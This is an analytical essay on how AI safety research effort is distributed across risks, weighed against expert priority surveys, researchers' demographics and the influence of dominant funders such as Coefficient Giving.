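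| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
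| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Research on interactions between AI systems also ranked highly, with every area in that category in the top 30. Machine-learning theory ranked near the bottom.

The survey's main weakness is the small number of raters per area, shown in brackets. Of 515 invited researchers, 53 responded, and they gave 546 assessments, or about five per area. If one of the three people who rated the importance of weapons evaluations had scored it one point lower, the area would have fallen from second place to fifth. The broad pattern is more reliable than the ranking, because several evaluation areas scored well with partly different raters.

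O'Brien and colleagues also describe eight areas as highly important but not tractable at this scale of funding, although their table lists nine. Six concern security: controlling access to models, securing the supply chain, protecting model weights, isolating computations from the machines' operators, detecting tampered models or data, and preventing a model from copying itself off its developer's servers. Two concern what goes on inside models, namely how they reason and how to get them to reveal what they know. The ninth is iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme for training stronger systems with the help of weaker ones. It has the smallest gap between its importance and tractability scores, so it is probably the one left out of the eight. How models reason still ranks twelfth for promise despite a tractability score of 3.50, because promise is the product of the two scores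 and its importance score is 5.00.

Security specialists have described a similar trade-off. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* summarises an agenda that the company wrote with the research institute RAND and others, using input from more than 20 experts. Its most cost-effective priorities are shared resources, assessment protocols and incident-response practices. Its most important ones tend to need government action, large partnerships or deep technical research, for instance to make isolated computing widely usable. O'Brien and colleagues also include isolated computing in their list of hard problems. Ranking work by importance can therefore give a different order from ranking it by what the next few million dollars would achieve, so a research portfolio that looks skewed under one ranking may look sensible under the other.

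### Matching topics to risks

Comparing research with the Delphi ratings requires a *crosswalk*, a table that matches the categories of one classification to those of another. Here it must match research topics, which are mostly methods, to risks.

Take five topics and four risks. In a first matching, alignment training addresses misalignment. Red-teaming and biorisk research address weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous-capability evaluations address dangerous capabilities, and governance research addresses power centralization. For each risk,

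ratio = research share / priority share,

where the research share is the risk's part of all the papers on these five topics, and the priority share is its part of the four chances of catastrophe added together. A ratio of 1 means that research is in proportion to the experts' concern.

The public dataset behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety* has 827 papers on the five topics at the three machine-learning conferences. Of these, 55 are dangerous-capability evaluations, a research share of 6.7%. The four chances of catastrophe are 17%, 21%, 21.5% and 18%, which add up to 77.5. Dangerous capabilities account for 21.5 of that total, a priority share of 27.7%. Dividing 6.7 by 27.7 gives 0.24, so dangerous capabilities get about a quarter of a proportionate share of the research.

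Red-teaming could equally be matched with dangerous capabilities, since a red team that gets weapons advice out of a model has learned something about what the model can do. The table gives the ratios under both matchings, for the three conferences and for the ten venues in the other count.

| Risk | Priority share | First matching, three conferences | First matching, ten venues | Red-teaming moved, three conferences | Red-teaming moved, ten venues |
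|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 21.9% | 2.52 | 2.13 | 2.52 | 2.13 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 27.1% | 1.29 | 1.83 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 27.7% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 1.49 | 1.83 |
| Power centralization | 23.2% | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Moving red-teaming from weapons and cyberattacks to dangerous capabilities makes dangerous capabilities look over-researched instead of badly neglected, and does the reverse for weapons and cyberattacks. Splitting it evenly between the two gives 0.86 for dangerous capabilities and 0.65 for weapons and cyberattacks at the three conferences, so both look mildly neglected. No fact about the field settles which classification is right. Saeri and colleagues say that the two risks overlap, and that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

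The ratios also depend on how interpretability is classified. If it counts as work on misalignment, the ratio for misalignment at the three conferences rises from 2.52 to 3.42, and the ratio for weapons in the first matching falls from 1.29 to 0.72. But the Delphi study has a separate risk called "lack of transparency or interpretability", and matching interpretability to that risk would leave the table unchanged. Alignment training is also hard to classify, because it includes training models to refuse dangerous requests. If half of it counted towards weapons and cyberattacks, the ratio for misalignment would drop to 1.26.

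The choice of corpus matters more for small topics than for large ones. Under the first matching, the ratio for dangerous capabilities is five times as high at the three conferences as at the ten venues. A collection that goes beyond conferences would probably raise the ratio further. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), which also covers blog posts, lists 34 papers on capability evaluations, 13 on evaluations of autonomy and 6 on evaluations for weapons of mass destruction. The three conferences had published 3 biorisk papers in eight years.

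By comparison, the experts' uncertainty has little effect. The ratio for power centralization at the three conferences is 0.11 at one end of the experts' interval and 0.19 at the other. It is also the only ratio that stays below 1 under every change tried here. However, all of these versions rely on machine-learning and ethics venues, while much research on AI governance appears in law journals, policy journals and think-tank reports.

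Some of this trouble comes from sorting papers by method first and guessing the risk afterwards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead labelled papers by both the risks they address and the mitigations they propose, with up to three labels per paper. Labelling papers directly with the Delphi study's 24 risks would make the crosswalk unnecessary, though the labeller would still have to decide which risk an interpretability paper is about.

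The priority shares are also imperfect because they depend on how the risks are listed. A different list would give a different benchmark even if no expert changed their mind. MIT Sloan, in *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), cautions against adding the probabilities into one overall figure because the categories overlap. The sum of 77.5 therefore serves only to turn ratings into weights and is not itself a probability. Overlap distorts the weights too, since a concern split between two categories is counted twice. Of the 24 risks, six are about society and the environment and only two are about privacy and security.

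### What one more paper is worth

Even if the matching were beyond dispute, it wouldn't follow that research should be proportional to severity. A funder or researcher cares about how much harm the next piece of work would prevent, which depends on how much people have already done and on how far research can help.

A simple model shows what the proportional benchmark takes for granted. Let *S* be the severity of a risk, *n* the research effort spent on it and *k* a measure of tractability. Assume diminishing returns of a common kind, where each doubling of effort removes the same additional part of the risk. The benefit is then

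*S* × *k* × ln *n*,

and one more unit of effort is worth *S* × *k* / *n*. The best allocation makes that value equal for every risk, since otherwise moving effort from one risk to another would do more good. This requires *n* to be proportional to *S* × *k*. Effort should therefore follow severity alone only if all the risks are equally tractable.

At the three conferences, the ratio for misalignment is about 19 times the ratio for power centralization. If papers measured effort well, that allocation would be best under the model only if tractability, *k*, were about 19 times as large for alignment training as for governance research. Perhaps it is. Many of the experts' reasons for worrying about power centralization involved economies of scale and commercial influence, and Saeri and colleagues conclude that such problems call for competition policy and labour protections more than for technical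 safeguards.

The Delphi study offers weak evidence against so large a difference. Experts thought that cost-effective precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe by about 7 percentage points for power centralization and about 8 for misalignment. Using those reductions instead of severity to calculate the priority shares would raise the ratio for power centralization from 0.14 to 0.15. The evidence is weak because each expert imagined what precautions governments and companies might take, and these could include measures other than research, such as passing a competition law. Saeri and colleagues also note that the risks with the highest starting estimates had more room to fall.

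A risk that needs policy still needs research, because legislators have to know which laws would work. But that research is likely to be in other fields, so a fair comparison for power centralization would need a corpus that includes economics, law and political science.

The tractability objection is weaker for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists about tractability directly, and the specialists placed these evaluations near the top on both measures. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the work is underfunded relative to its importance, yet very few safety papers in either count are about it.

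Papers may undercount the work, however. For the ratio to reach 1 under the first matching, each paper on dangerous-capability evaluations would have to represent 5.4 times as much effort as a paper on the other topics at the three conferences, and 29 times as much at the ten venues. A factor of 5.4 is easy to believe, since conference counts miss evaluators' reports. METR alone has about 5% of the technical staff in the 2025 estimate of the field's size, twice the topic's 2.4% share of papers at the three conferences. A factor of 29 is harder to believe. Together, the two surveys and the paper counts make a reasonable case that evaluations were short of effort in early 2025, but they don't show how large the shortfall was.

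### When the experts share the field's skew

Experts on AI risk are often AI researchers or people who trained alongside them. If the field overlooks a risk, these experts may overlook it too, and comparing research effort with their assessments would not reveal the gap.

O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had written the publications used as examples of each research area, and 84% of those who answered the demographic questions were specialists in machine learning or computer science. Respondents therefore judged the importance of work much like their own. Because the answers were anonymous, the researchers could not check whether this inflated the scores. They also dropped 29 of the 105 areas because fewer than three people had rated them. Areas that few people study also have few people to rate them, so this rule is most likely to remove the most neglected areas, which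 are the most important ones for a survey of priorities to find.

The Delphi panel was broader, with people from banks, governments and civil society. But its members also rated only the risks they knew, so the 24 ratings come from 24 overlapping groups. The largest group, 163 people, rated lack of transparency or interpretability, which matches the field's most popular research topic, while only 34 rated environmental harm. But 155 people claimed expertise in governance failure, on which the machine-learning conferences publish very little, so the panel does not simply mirror the conferences.

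One question asked all the experts to choose, from the 24 risks, up to three that worried them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27% of experts), power centralization (24%) and disinformation (22%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity, which suggests that the specialists on a risk and the wider panel can see it quite differently.

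Some comparisons are still useful when experts and papers share a bias, because its likely direction is known. Experts who overrate the topics their own field studies make its portfolio look better than it is, so a gap that appears anyway, like the one for dangerous-capability evaluations, is more convincing. This reasoning fails if the experts and the papers are biased in different ways. For example, experts might have absorbed a concern with catastrophe from the field's early texts, while researchers write papers on whatever conferences accept. The ratings would then reflect the early thinkers' influence, and the gap would show only that few papers address catastrophe.

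Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. But tripling every probability would not change the priority shares. Exaggeration distorts the shares only if it is greater for some risks than others, as might happen if people find it easier to picture a cyberattack that kills thousands than a slow loss of economic independence.

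Panels from outside the field would be a better safeguard. Forecasters, insurers, epidemiologists and emergency planners could rate the same 24 risks on the same scale, as could members of the public, whom O'Brien and colleagues would like future surveys to include. If outsiders arrived at similar priority shares, the experts' common background could not explain a gap. Outsiders know less about what AI systems can do, and most could not judge whether $10 million would advance an unfamiliar technique, so it would make sense to ask them about severity and leave tractability to the specialists. They would also need to answer before reading the specialists' reasons, or they would pick up the outlook they were meant to check.

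Research effort could also be compared with records of actual harm instead of opinion polls. MIT Sloan describes a tracker that links risks to more than 1,400 AI incidents. Incident counts would give a benchmark for fraud or discrimination, but they depend on what journalists report and would give no weight to a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. They would also favour harms that narrower definitions of AI safety classify as ethics, so the analyst would have to add ethics papers to the corpus before calling those harms neglected.

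## The case that who the researchers are shapes what they study

Several critics think AI safety neglects discrimination and other everyday harms because few of its members are likely to suffer them.

### The critics' argument

Timnit Gebru, who works on AI ethics, states this view most directly in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). She describes effective altruism as an "overwhelmingly white male group" and says its ideology now drives the research agenda in AI.

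Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have since made a historical argument for the claim. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces their paper by asking how artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, became a goal at all. They trace the goal back to eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children, through seven overlapping ideologies whose initials form the acronym, including effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label tells us anything. Even if the history is right, it is about why people try to build very capable AI, not why safety researchers write so much about interpretability and so little about biorisk. It is also about inherited ideas, which researchers of any background could adopt.

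Silva and Oduro develop the argument furthest, using the work of Sylvia Wynter, a theorist of race and colonialism. Wynter argues that modern Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he were humanity as a whole, and casts Black and Indigenous people as less than human. Silva and Oduro argue that whoever defines "safety" in AI likewise decides whose well-being stands for everyone's. As a result, they say, harms that would reach the dominant group count as catastrophes, while harms to Black people count as bias. They cite AI companies' frameworks for deciding which dangers would make them restrict a model. Most of these cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do address it.

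A defender of the field would answer that human extinction would kill Black people too, so severity is enough to explain where the boundary lies. Silva and Oduro reply that racism has been catastrophic, and that the answer depends on who defines catastrophe. It would help to compare harms of similar size that fall on different groups and see which ones the field studies. Their study doesn't do this, and one of its results fits the theory poorly. If researchers concentrated on dangers that could reach people like themselves, biological weapons and scheming AI should be popular topics, but they are nearly as scarce in the paper counts as race is.

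Silva and Oduro stated in advance which results would contradict them. One was a rise in research on race at the machine-learning and language-technology conferences alongside the rise in safety research. That didn't happen. Safety's share of all papers grew about thirteenfold between 2020 and 2025, while papers focused on race stayed at 5–7% of ethics research and remained concentrated at the ethics venues. But the other explanations predict the same result. Race would also be missing if funders paid only for work on catastrophe, or if the field's founders had written only about extinction. Silva and Oduro recorded nothing about the papers' authors, so their study can show that a topic is absent but can't link its absence to who the researchers are.

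In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe how people come to share an outlook. They call AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group with common values and common ways of producing knowledge. They say forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions help sustain it. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the books it recommends, follows the forums and ends up building language models at a tech company. A set of ideas distinguishes this student, and nothing in the story depends on gender or race, although a campus group that grows through friendships will tend to recruit people like its existing members.

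### How background could affect topics

These critics have several different processes in mind, and each predicts something different.

One way researchers' backgrounds could shape what they study is through personal exposure to harms. If a toxicity filter keeps flagging someone's dialect as abusive, that person has a reason to study toxicity filters that other researchers lack. If exposure matters, groups should differ most in how much they study harms that affect them unequally, and these differences should remain among people with the same training. Groups should differ little on topics that nobody meets in daily life, such as a model's internal computations.

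Another possible explanation is that groups differ on average in their values and interests, whether or not they have suffered any harm. If so, surveys should show these differences across many topics, and before people enter the field. Recruiting more women would then change the topics only if the new recruits held different values from the men already there, so a programme that selected men and women for the same outlook would not change them.

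Networks could also narrow the field even if people did not differ in what they want. Lawrence Wagner, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that grantmakers favour names they recognise, that fellowships ask for a track record in a field that has hardly recruited from historically Black colleges, and that employers who look for "culture fit" in practice test familiarity with certain forum threads. "None of this requires anyone to be prejudiced," Wagner writes. If networks explain the narrowness, newcomers should study topics similar to those of the people who let them in. Recruiting women or Black researchers through the same contacts would then change the field's demographics but have little effect on its research.

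### What people say they want to study

The most direct evidence comes from the 719 MATS applicants. MATS found that a larger percentage of men than women said they were interested in mechanistic interpretability, while the reverse was true for governance and cooperative AI (research on cooperation between AI systems).

Personal exposure to harm is a poor explanation for this pattern, since hardly anyone has been harmed by a lack of mechanistic interpretability. Differences in interests or training explain it better. Later MATS figures on gender and race add little because they aren't broken down by topic.

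The AE Studio survey of alignment researchers offers some evidence on values. Berg and colleagues found that women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as fundamentally about controlling AI instead of coexisting with it, and slightly less likely to think the work requires a background in computer science, mathematics or a similar subject. MATS thought the first result matched its female applicants' interest in cooperative AI. The match is loose, because cooperation between AI systems differs from coexistence between AI and people.

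The sample includes so few women that only a large difference between men's and women's answers would be convincing. If answers on the survey's five-point scale typically varied by about one point, the men's and women's averages would have to differ by about 0.6 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Berg and colleagues call the project exploratory, and they compared the groups on many questions, which makes it more likely that some difference would appear by chance.

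Another result suggests that attitudes may not matter much for what gets done. More than 55% of the mostly male sample agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, a view women held more strongly. Since most respondents already wanted this change, something other than researchers' wishes must have held it back, such as a lack of jobs for people from other disciplines.

Berg and colleagues also found that personality and moral values predicted people's positions on alignment better than chance. How much someone valued liberty was the best predictor of whether they supported a pause in AI development. This supports the idea that values shape research, but values don't correspond closely to demographics. Only four respondents called themselves conservative, and a group with equal numbers of men and women from the same part of the political spectrum might still share most of its blind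 spots.

Larger samples exist for the effective altruism movement, from which AI safety has drawn many of its people. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, analysed about 1,850 responses on how much priority to give AI risk, climate change, global poverty and other causes. It used regression, which estimates the link with one characteristic while holding others fixed. The strongest predictor was engagement with the movement. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, against 29.7% for the less engaged. Women and non-binary people gave climate change and mental health higher priority than men did, but being a man was only marginally linked to giving more to longtermist causes.

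This survey also provides the closest available data on race and country. *EA Survey* reports that in the 2022 round, being white and being male each predicted a preference for longtermist causes over nearer-term ones, with other factors held fixed. The 2024 analysis found no substantial link between ethnicity and how people would divide resources, but the two rounds measured the preference differently, so the earlier link may still hold. Pedersen and Moss at first found differences between Americans and everyone else, then discarded them as misleading because a few countries, such as India and the Philippines, seemed to be responsible.

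These results favour networks and shared ideas over demographics, but less strongly than they first appear. Everyone in the sample had already joined the movement. If its focus on AI puts off more women than men, the women who remain will be unusually sympathetic to it, and the survey will understate the difference between men and women in general. Engagement is also hard to interpret, because people may spend time in the movement as a result of caring about AI risk, rather than the other way round. And the survey compares AI risk with other causes, so it can't show whether anyone would choose governance over interpretability.

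### From interests to places and papers

Stating an interest takes little effort, and many applicants never become researchers, so finding the same pattern in published work would be more convincing. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, by Joshua Tint, comes close for language technology. Tint used profiles and news articles to identify the gender of the 50 most prominent authors for each of 15 keywords, which avoids the errors of guessing from names. Women made up 34% of the authors under the three keywords related to fairness and 18% under the other twelve. With 750 authors, a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

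The topics also differed in where researchers worked. Researchers at Asian institutions made up 10% of authors on fairness, compared with 27% on the other topics, while the North American share was 48% on fairness and 40% on the others. These figures show where people work, not where they come from, and a university's location affects which projects and funds are available. Fairness had more women but fewer researchers in Asia, so a field can become more mixed by gender and less mixed by region.

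The gender gap has several possible causes. Women may choose fairness because bias affects them. Tint also suggests that fairness groups may be more welcoming, that students follow role models of their own gender, and that male professors elsewhere may prefer male students. In those cases the topic influences who joins, which is the reverse of the critics' claim. If a woman would rather have worked on machine translation but ended up in fairness research because the translation groups were unfriendly, we could infer little from her presence there about what women want to study.

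In AI safety, applicants must also choose from what is on offer. For the winter 2024–25 programme, one of the two in the applicant data, MATS describes a "chain of trust". Twelve advisers rated 87 prospective mentors, MATS used the ratings to choose among them, and the mentors chose the fellows. The programme then had 77 places:

| Track | Places | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 24 | 31% |
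| Interpretability | 18 | 23% |
| Evaluations | 17 | 22% |
| AI agency, including cooperative AI | 10 | 13% |
| Governance | 8 | 10% |

Governance and cooperative AI, the interests more common among women, belonged to the two smallest tracks. Even if twice as many women had applied, governance would still have had eight places unless MATS had added more in response.

Most of the advisers were already established in the field, so the networks account predicts that they would choose mentors like themselves. The evidence is mixed. Half of the advisers worked on interpretability, yet its share fell from 28% of the mentors who applied to 18% of those accepted. MATS also admitted some mentors with middling ratings to widen the range of research, partly to offset any bias among its advisers. But half of the advisers worked on control or red-teaming, and the share of oversight and control rose from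 21% of applicants to 29% of accepted mentors. Without the advisers' individual ratings, outsiders can't tell whether they favoured their own topics or the better proposals.

### Is training a rival cause or part of the route?

MATS suggested that training explains its applicants' interests, but it relied on figures for whole disciplines. In those figures, men make up about 80% of people in software engineering and physics and about 60% in mathematics, while women make up about 60% in the humanities. MATS didn't report whether men and women with the same training had different interests, a comparison that would test its explanation.

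An invented example shows how training could account for the whole gap. Suppose 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants have a technical degree. In both groups, half of those with a technical degree want to work on interpretability, and a fifth of those without one do. Then 38% of the men and 29% of the women want to work on it, a gap of nine percentage points, even though gender makes no difference among people with the same training.

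Defenders of the composition account can accept all these numbers and still reject the obvious conclusion that training matters here and composition doesn't. Women are scarce in physics for reasons that include schooling, expectations and how physics departments treat them. If gender influences what people study at university, and their studies influence which AI topics they choose, then training is a mediator, and comparing only men and women with the same degree would hide gender's effect.

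Which side is right depends on what one proposes to change. In the example, a fellowship that accepts only technical graduates could replace every man with a woman, and half of its applicants would still want to study interpretability. If it also accepted historians and lawyers, that share would fall, even if all of the newcomers were men. A programme that wants a wider range of topics would therefore do better to recruit by discipline than by gender. But if the question is why the field looks the way it does, the explanation should include whatever kept women out of physics.

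A third possibility is that an earlier interest explains both a researcher's degree and her topic. A student who cares about how institutions work may choose law, and later AI governance, for that reason. Her degree would then not have led her to the topic, and her gender would not have affected her topic through her degree. A survey that asked applicants what they cared about before university would help to separate these cases, though their memories may be unreliable.

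Training is unlikely to explain everything, because gender differences also appear within disciplines. *Gender Differences in Research Topic and Method Selection* (2026) looked at first authors in three leading journals of library and information science. There were about four women for every six men overall, but the ratio differed significantly from that in 14 of 17 topics. Women were overrepresented in research on health information and school libraries, and men in research on search algorithms. Men were also overrepresented in information ethics, so women may not lean towards ethics in every field. Training could still explain some of these differences, because people within one discipline may have different first degrees.

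### What happens when different people do take part

AI ethics is a partial test of the composition account, because it studies racism even though it appears to have few Black researchers. Data & Society's *Blooming in Muddy Waters* (2023) reports that Black, Indigenous and other scholars of colour remain underrepresented at AI ethics conferences, despite their foundational contributions to the subject. The comparison is not decisive, since ethics may still have more such scholars than safety does, and a small number of people can establish a topic that others then take up. But it suggests that a field's openness to a topic matters as well as how many such scholars it has.

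A field's standards of evidence affect how open it is to newcomers' concerns. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), based on interviews with 75 researchers, developers and activists, found that AI ethics work gained legitimacy by relying on numbers and automation, but not by drawing on lived experience. Someone who joins AI safety because of a harm they have seen may therefore have to turn it into a benchmark before colleagues take it seriously. Safety papers rely overwhelmingly on automated metrics. By contrast, Silva and Oduro found that 21% of the papers naming Black communities used evidence from participants and 19% used evidence from deployed systems. A newcomer who adopted the safety field's usual methods would find such harms harder to study.

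Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) make the general point in *Virtual diversity* that more demographic diversity doesn't always bring more diversity of knowledge. It is most likely to when people's lives have taught them something relevant that their colleagues don't know. That seems more plausible for work on biased toxicity filters than for work on the mathematics of interpretability.

*Whose Safety?* may itself be an example of how the makeup of the field influences what it studies. Silva did most of the research during a fellowship at an organisation called Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and the study addressed a question about Black communities that earlier counts of safety papers had not covered. But the fellowship also supported the work, so it also fits the view that researchers study what somebody is willing to fund.

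## The case that funders set the agenda

AI safety researchers need funding, and most of the philanthropic money in the field comes from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

### One dominant grantmaker

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what the field's main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. (Manifund is a platform where people post funding proposals in public.)

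| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
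| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Three newer grantmakers | none or no figure | $66 million |

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 column and 54% of the 2026 column, though some money is counted in more than one row. The 2026 share depends on money that may not arrive. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, for example, is an estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of the grants.

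Manifund reached $409 million by adding Coefficient's AI fund ($324.3 million) and its global catastrophic risks fund ($85.0 million), so the total may include grants that have little to do with AI. It also leaves out grants missing from Coefficient's public database. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. That description doesn't mention policy work, which would add to the total. The $60 million figure for Longview comes from a member of its staff, and a larger figure of $75 million covers all its causes. Whether Coefficient's total is $409 million or $351 million, it gave about six or seven times as much as the $60 million from Longview, the next largest funder.

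AI safety research has fewer separate donors than funders. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz also financed $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. But a different group of people, SFF's own evaluators, recommended those grants, and who judges the projects probably affects the choice of topics more than who pays for them.

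Governments are the other large source of funding. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post that compiles 79 grants and public programmes up to mid-2026, concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but its figures don't establish this. The government money it records totals $339 million, some of it in budgets that run for up to five years, and Coefficient committed more than that in 2025 alone. The post itemises only $177 million in grants from Open Philanthropy over the whole period, so it must be missing most of the recent ones.

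Researchers can also apply for government grants. The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has made 60 grants and has £27 million in total support, some of it from companies and charities. These totals exclude what universities and frontier labs pay their own researchers, so Coefficient's share of all AI safety spending must be smaller than its share of grants.

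### How money could move topics

Funders can request research on the topics they want. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving published a call for proposals that named several priority directions for technical research. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the call helped raise its technical grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited work on AI governance, including law and international coordination. Schmidt Sciences issued three calls in 2026, on trustworthy AI, interpretability and multi-agent safety. Industry money can be directed in the same way. The grants in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* followed calls on subjects such as biosecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. Such calls can also widen the range of research. Reserving money for multi-agent safety should do this,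 because there are few papers on it.

Grants also determine who can stay in the field. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. Coefficient has also run a programme to support people who wanted to change careers. In September 2026 it handed that programme to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation it funds. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity.

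Few people make these funding decisions. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and fund dozens or hundreds of people to work full-time. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

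Funding a team can lead to research on a topic that the funder didn't ask for. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy gave the nonprofit Redwood Research $20.1 million in 2021 and 2022, and Redwood had a formal research agenda on AI control by 2023. If that order is right, the money supported a team that then developed the topic. Coefficient says it gave its early grantees a lot of flexibility, which fits this reading. The funder still influenced what the field studies, but a list of its preferred topics in 2021 would not have predicted the work on AI control.

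Applicants may also drop an idea because they expect funders to reject it. They have to guess much of what funders would accept, because Coefficient usually finds projects through its own research, and Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis mostly do the same. Those guesses can be wrong. SFF expected to give $2–4 million through its "Freedom" track in 2026 but recommended $31 million, more than through any other track, so an applicant who avoided that track because it looked small would have misjudged it.

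This route has the least evidence of the three, because grants databases don't record ideas that researchers abandon before writing a proposal. Funders could ask applicants what they would study with unrestricted money and compare the answers with their proposals. Ideally, a third party would do this so that applicants had no reason to flatter the funder.

### Changing a field without changing minds

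A funder can change what a field concludes even if every researcher ignores its wishes. Holman and Bruner (2017) show how in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, using the history of drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. A group around Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

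Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. One of them, Morganroth, had held the same views before the companies paid him. When another researcher, Robert Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. The funded researchers published more, wrote textbooks and sat on official panels, and their method became the standard one. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs raised the risk of death. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

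Holman and Bruner turn this into a model of 20 researchers trying to find the better of two treatments. In each round, each researcher tests the treatment they believe is better, shares the results and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Their methods differ, so some of them overestimate the worse treatment. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the newcomer copies an existing researcher's method. The chance of copying a particular researcher equals that researcher's share of all trials.

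A company then pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes its product look good enough. The money doesn't change the recipients' beliefs or methods. But their results now make up more of the evidence, and they train more of the newcomers, so the group settles on the better treatment less often. Even small amounts of money have this effect. It can't happen if everyone starts with the same method, because the company then has nobody to favour.

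The same process could affect topics. In an invented example, a quarter of researchers study evaluations and the rest study interpretability. A funder doubles the output of anyone who studies evaluations, and newcomers choose topics in proportion to existing output. If *x* is the share of researchers on evaluations, the share after everyone has been replaced once is

2*x* / (1 + *x*).

It rises from 25% to 40%, then to 57% and 73%, although no researcher changes topic. This example leaves out limits that real fields have, such as the number of jobs and the funder's patience.

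The comparison with drug companies is imperfect because a company wants a particular answer, while a grantmaker may just want good research. Growth in a topic is also not a mistake if the topic deserves it. The model explains how a funder's preferences could spread, whether or not those preferences are sound.

Holman and Bruner's model also bears on whether more funders would help. When they add an independent agency that supports the most productive researchers, the group becomes less accurate, because the company's money has already made the researchers it favours more productive, so the agency funds them too. The agency improves accuracy only if it ignores the work the company paid for. In AI safety, a new grantmaker that relied on publication records or references from established organisations could likewise reinforce Coefficient's earlier choices.

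### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Selection matters more if established researchers are hard to move to new topics, as they are in biomedicine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside money for named topics. Myers used software to score how similar each call for applications was to a scientist's earlier papers, then compared the scores with who applied. Similarity affected applications much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile.

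Scientists needed about four times as much funding to take on a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the difference as $1 million a year, which implies a starting grant of about $330,000. One standard deviation is a small change of direction. In an example from Myers, a scientist has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and the possible next projects range from a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys to a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses, which are two standard deviations apart.

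At that price, all the money Coefficient spent on technical safety in 2025 would have moved about 157 scientists by one standard deviation. AI safety researchers are probably cheaper to move. Biomedical scientists often own equipment that costs more than $100,000 and have spent years learning a specialty, whereas most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey were under 30. Funders may therefore have more influence over topics in AI safety than in biomedicine, especially among newcomers, though Myers's results can't show how much more.

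A change in research topic may also be temporary. In its summary of the work, the American Council on Science and Health reports that many scientists returned to their main interests when the grant ended. But targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, which Myers found may more than make up for the extra cost.

NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls for proposals partly to fill gaps in their portfolio. A funder with that aim makes a field less skewed than its researchers would on their own. Coefficient likewise says it looks for neglected problems, so even strong evidence that it influences which topics researchers study would not establish whether it causes the skew or reduces it.

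### Which topics the grants pay for

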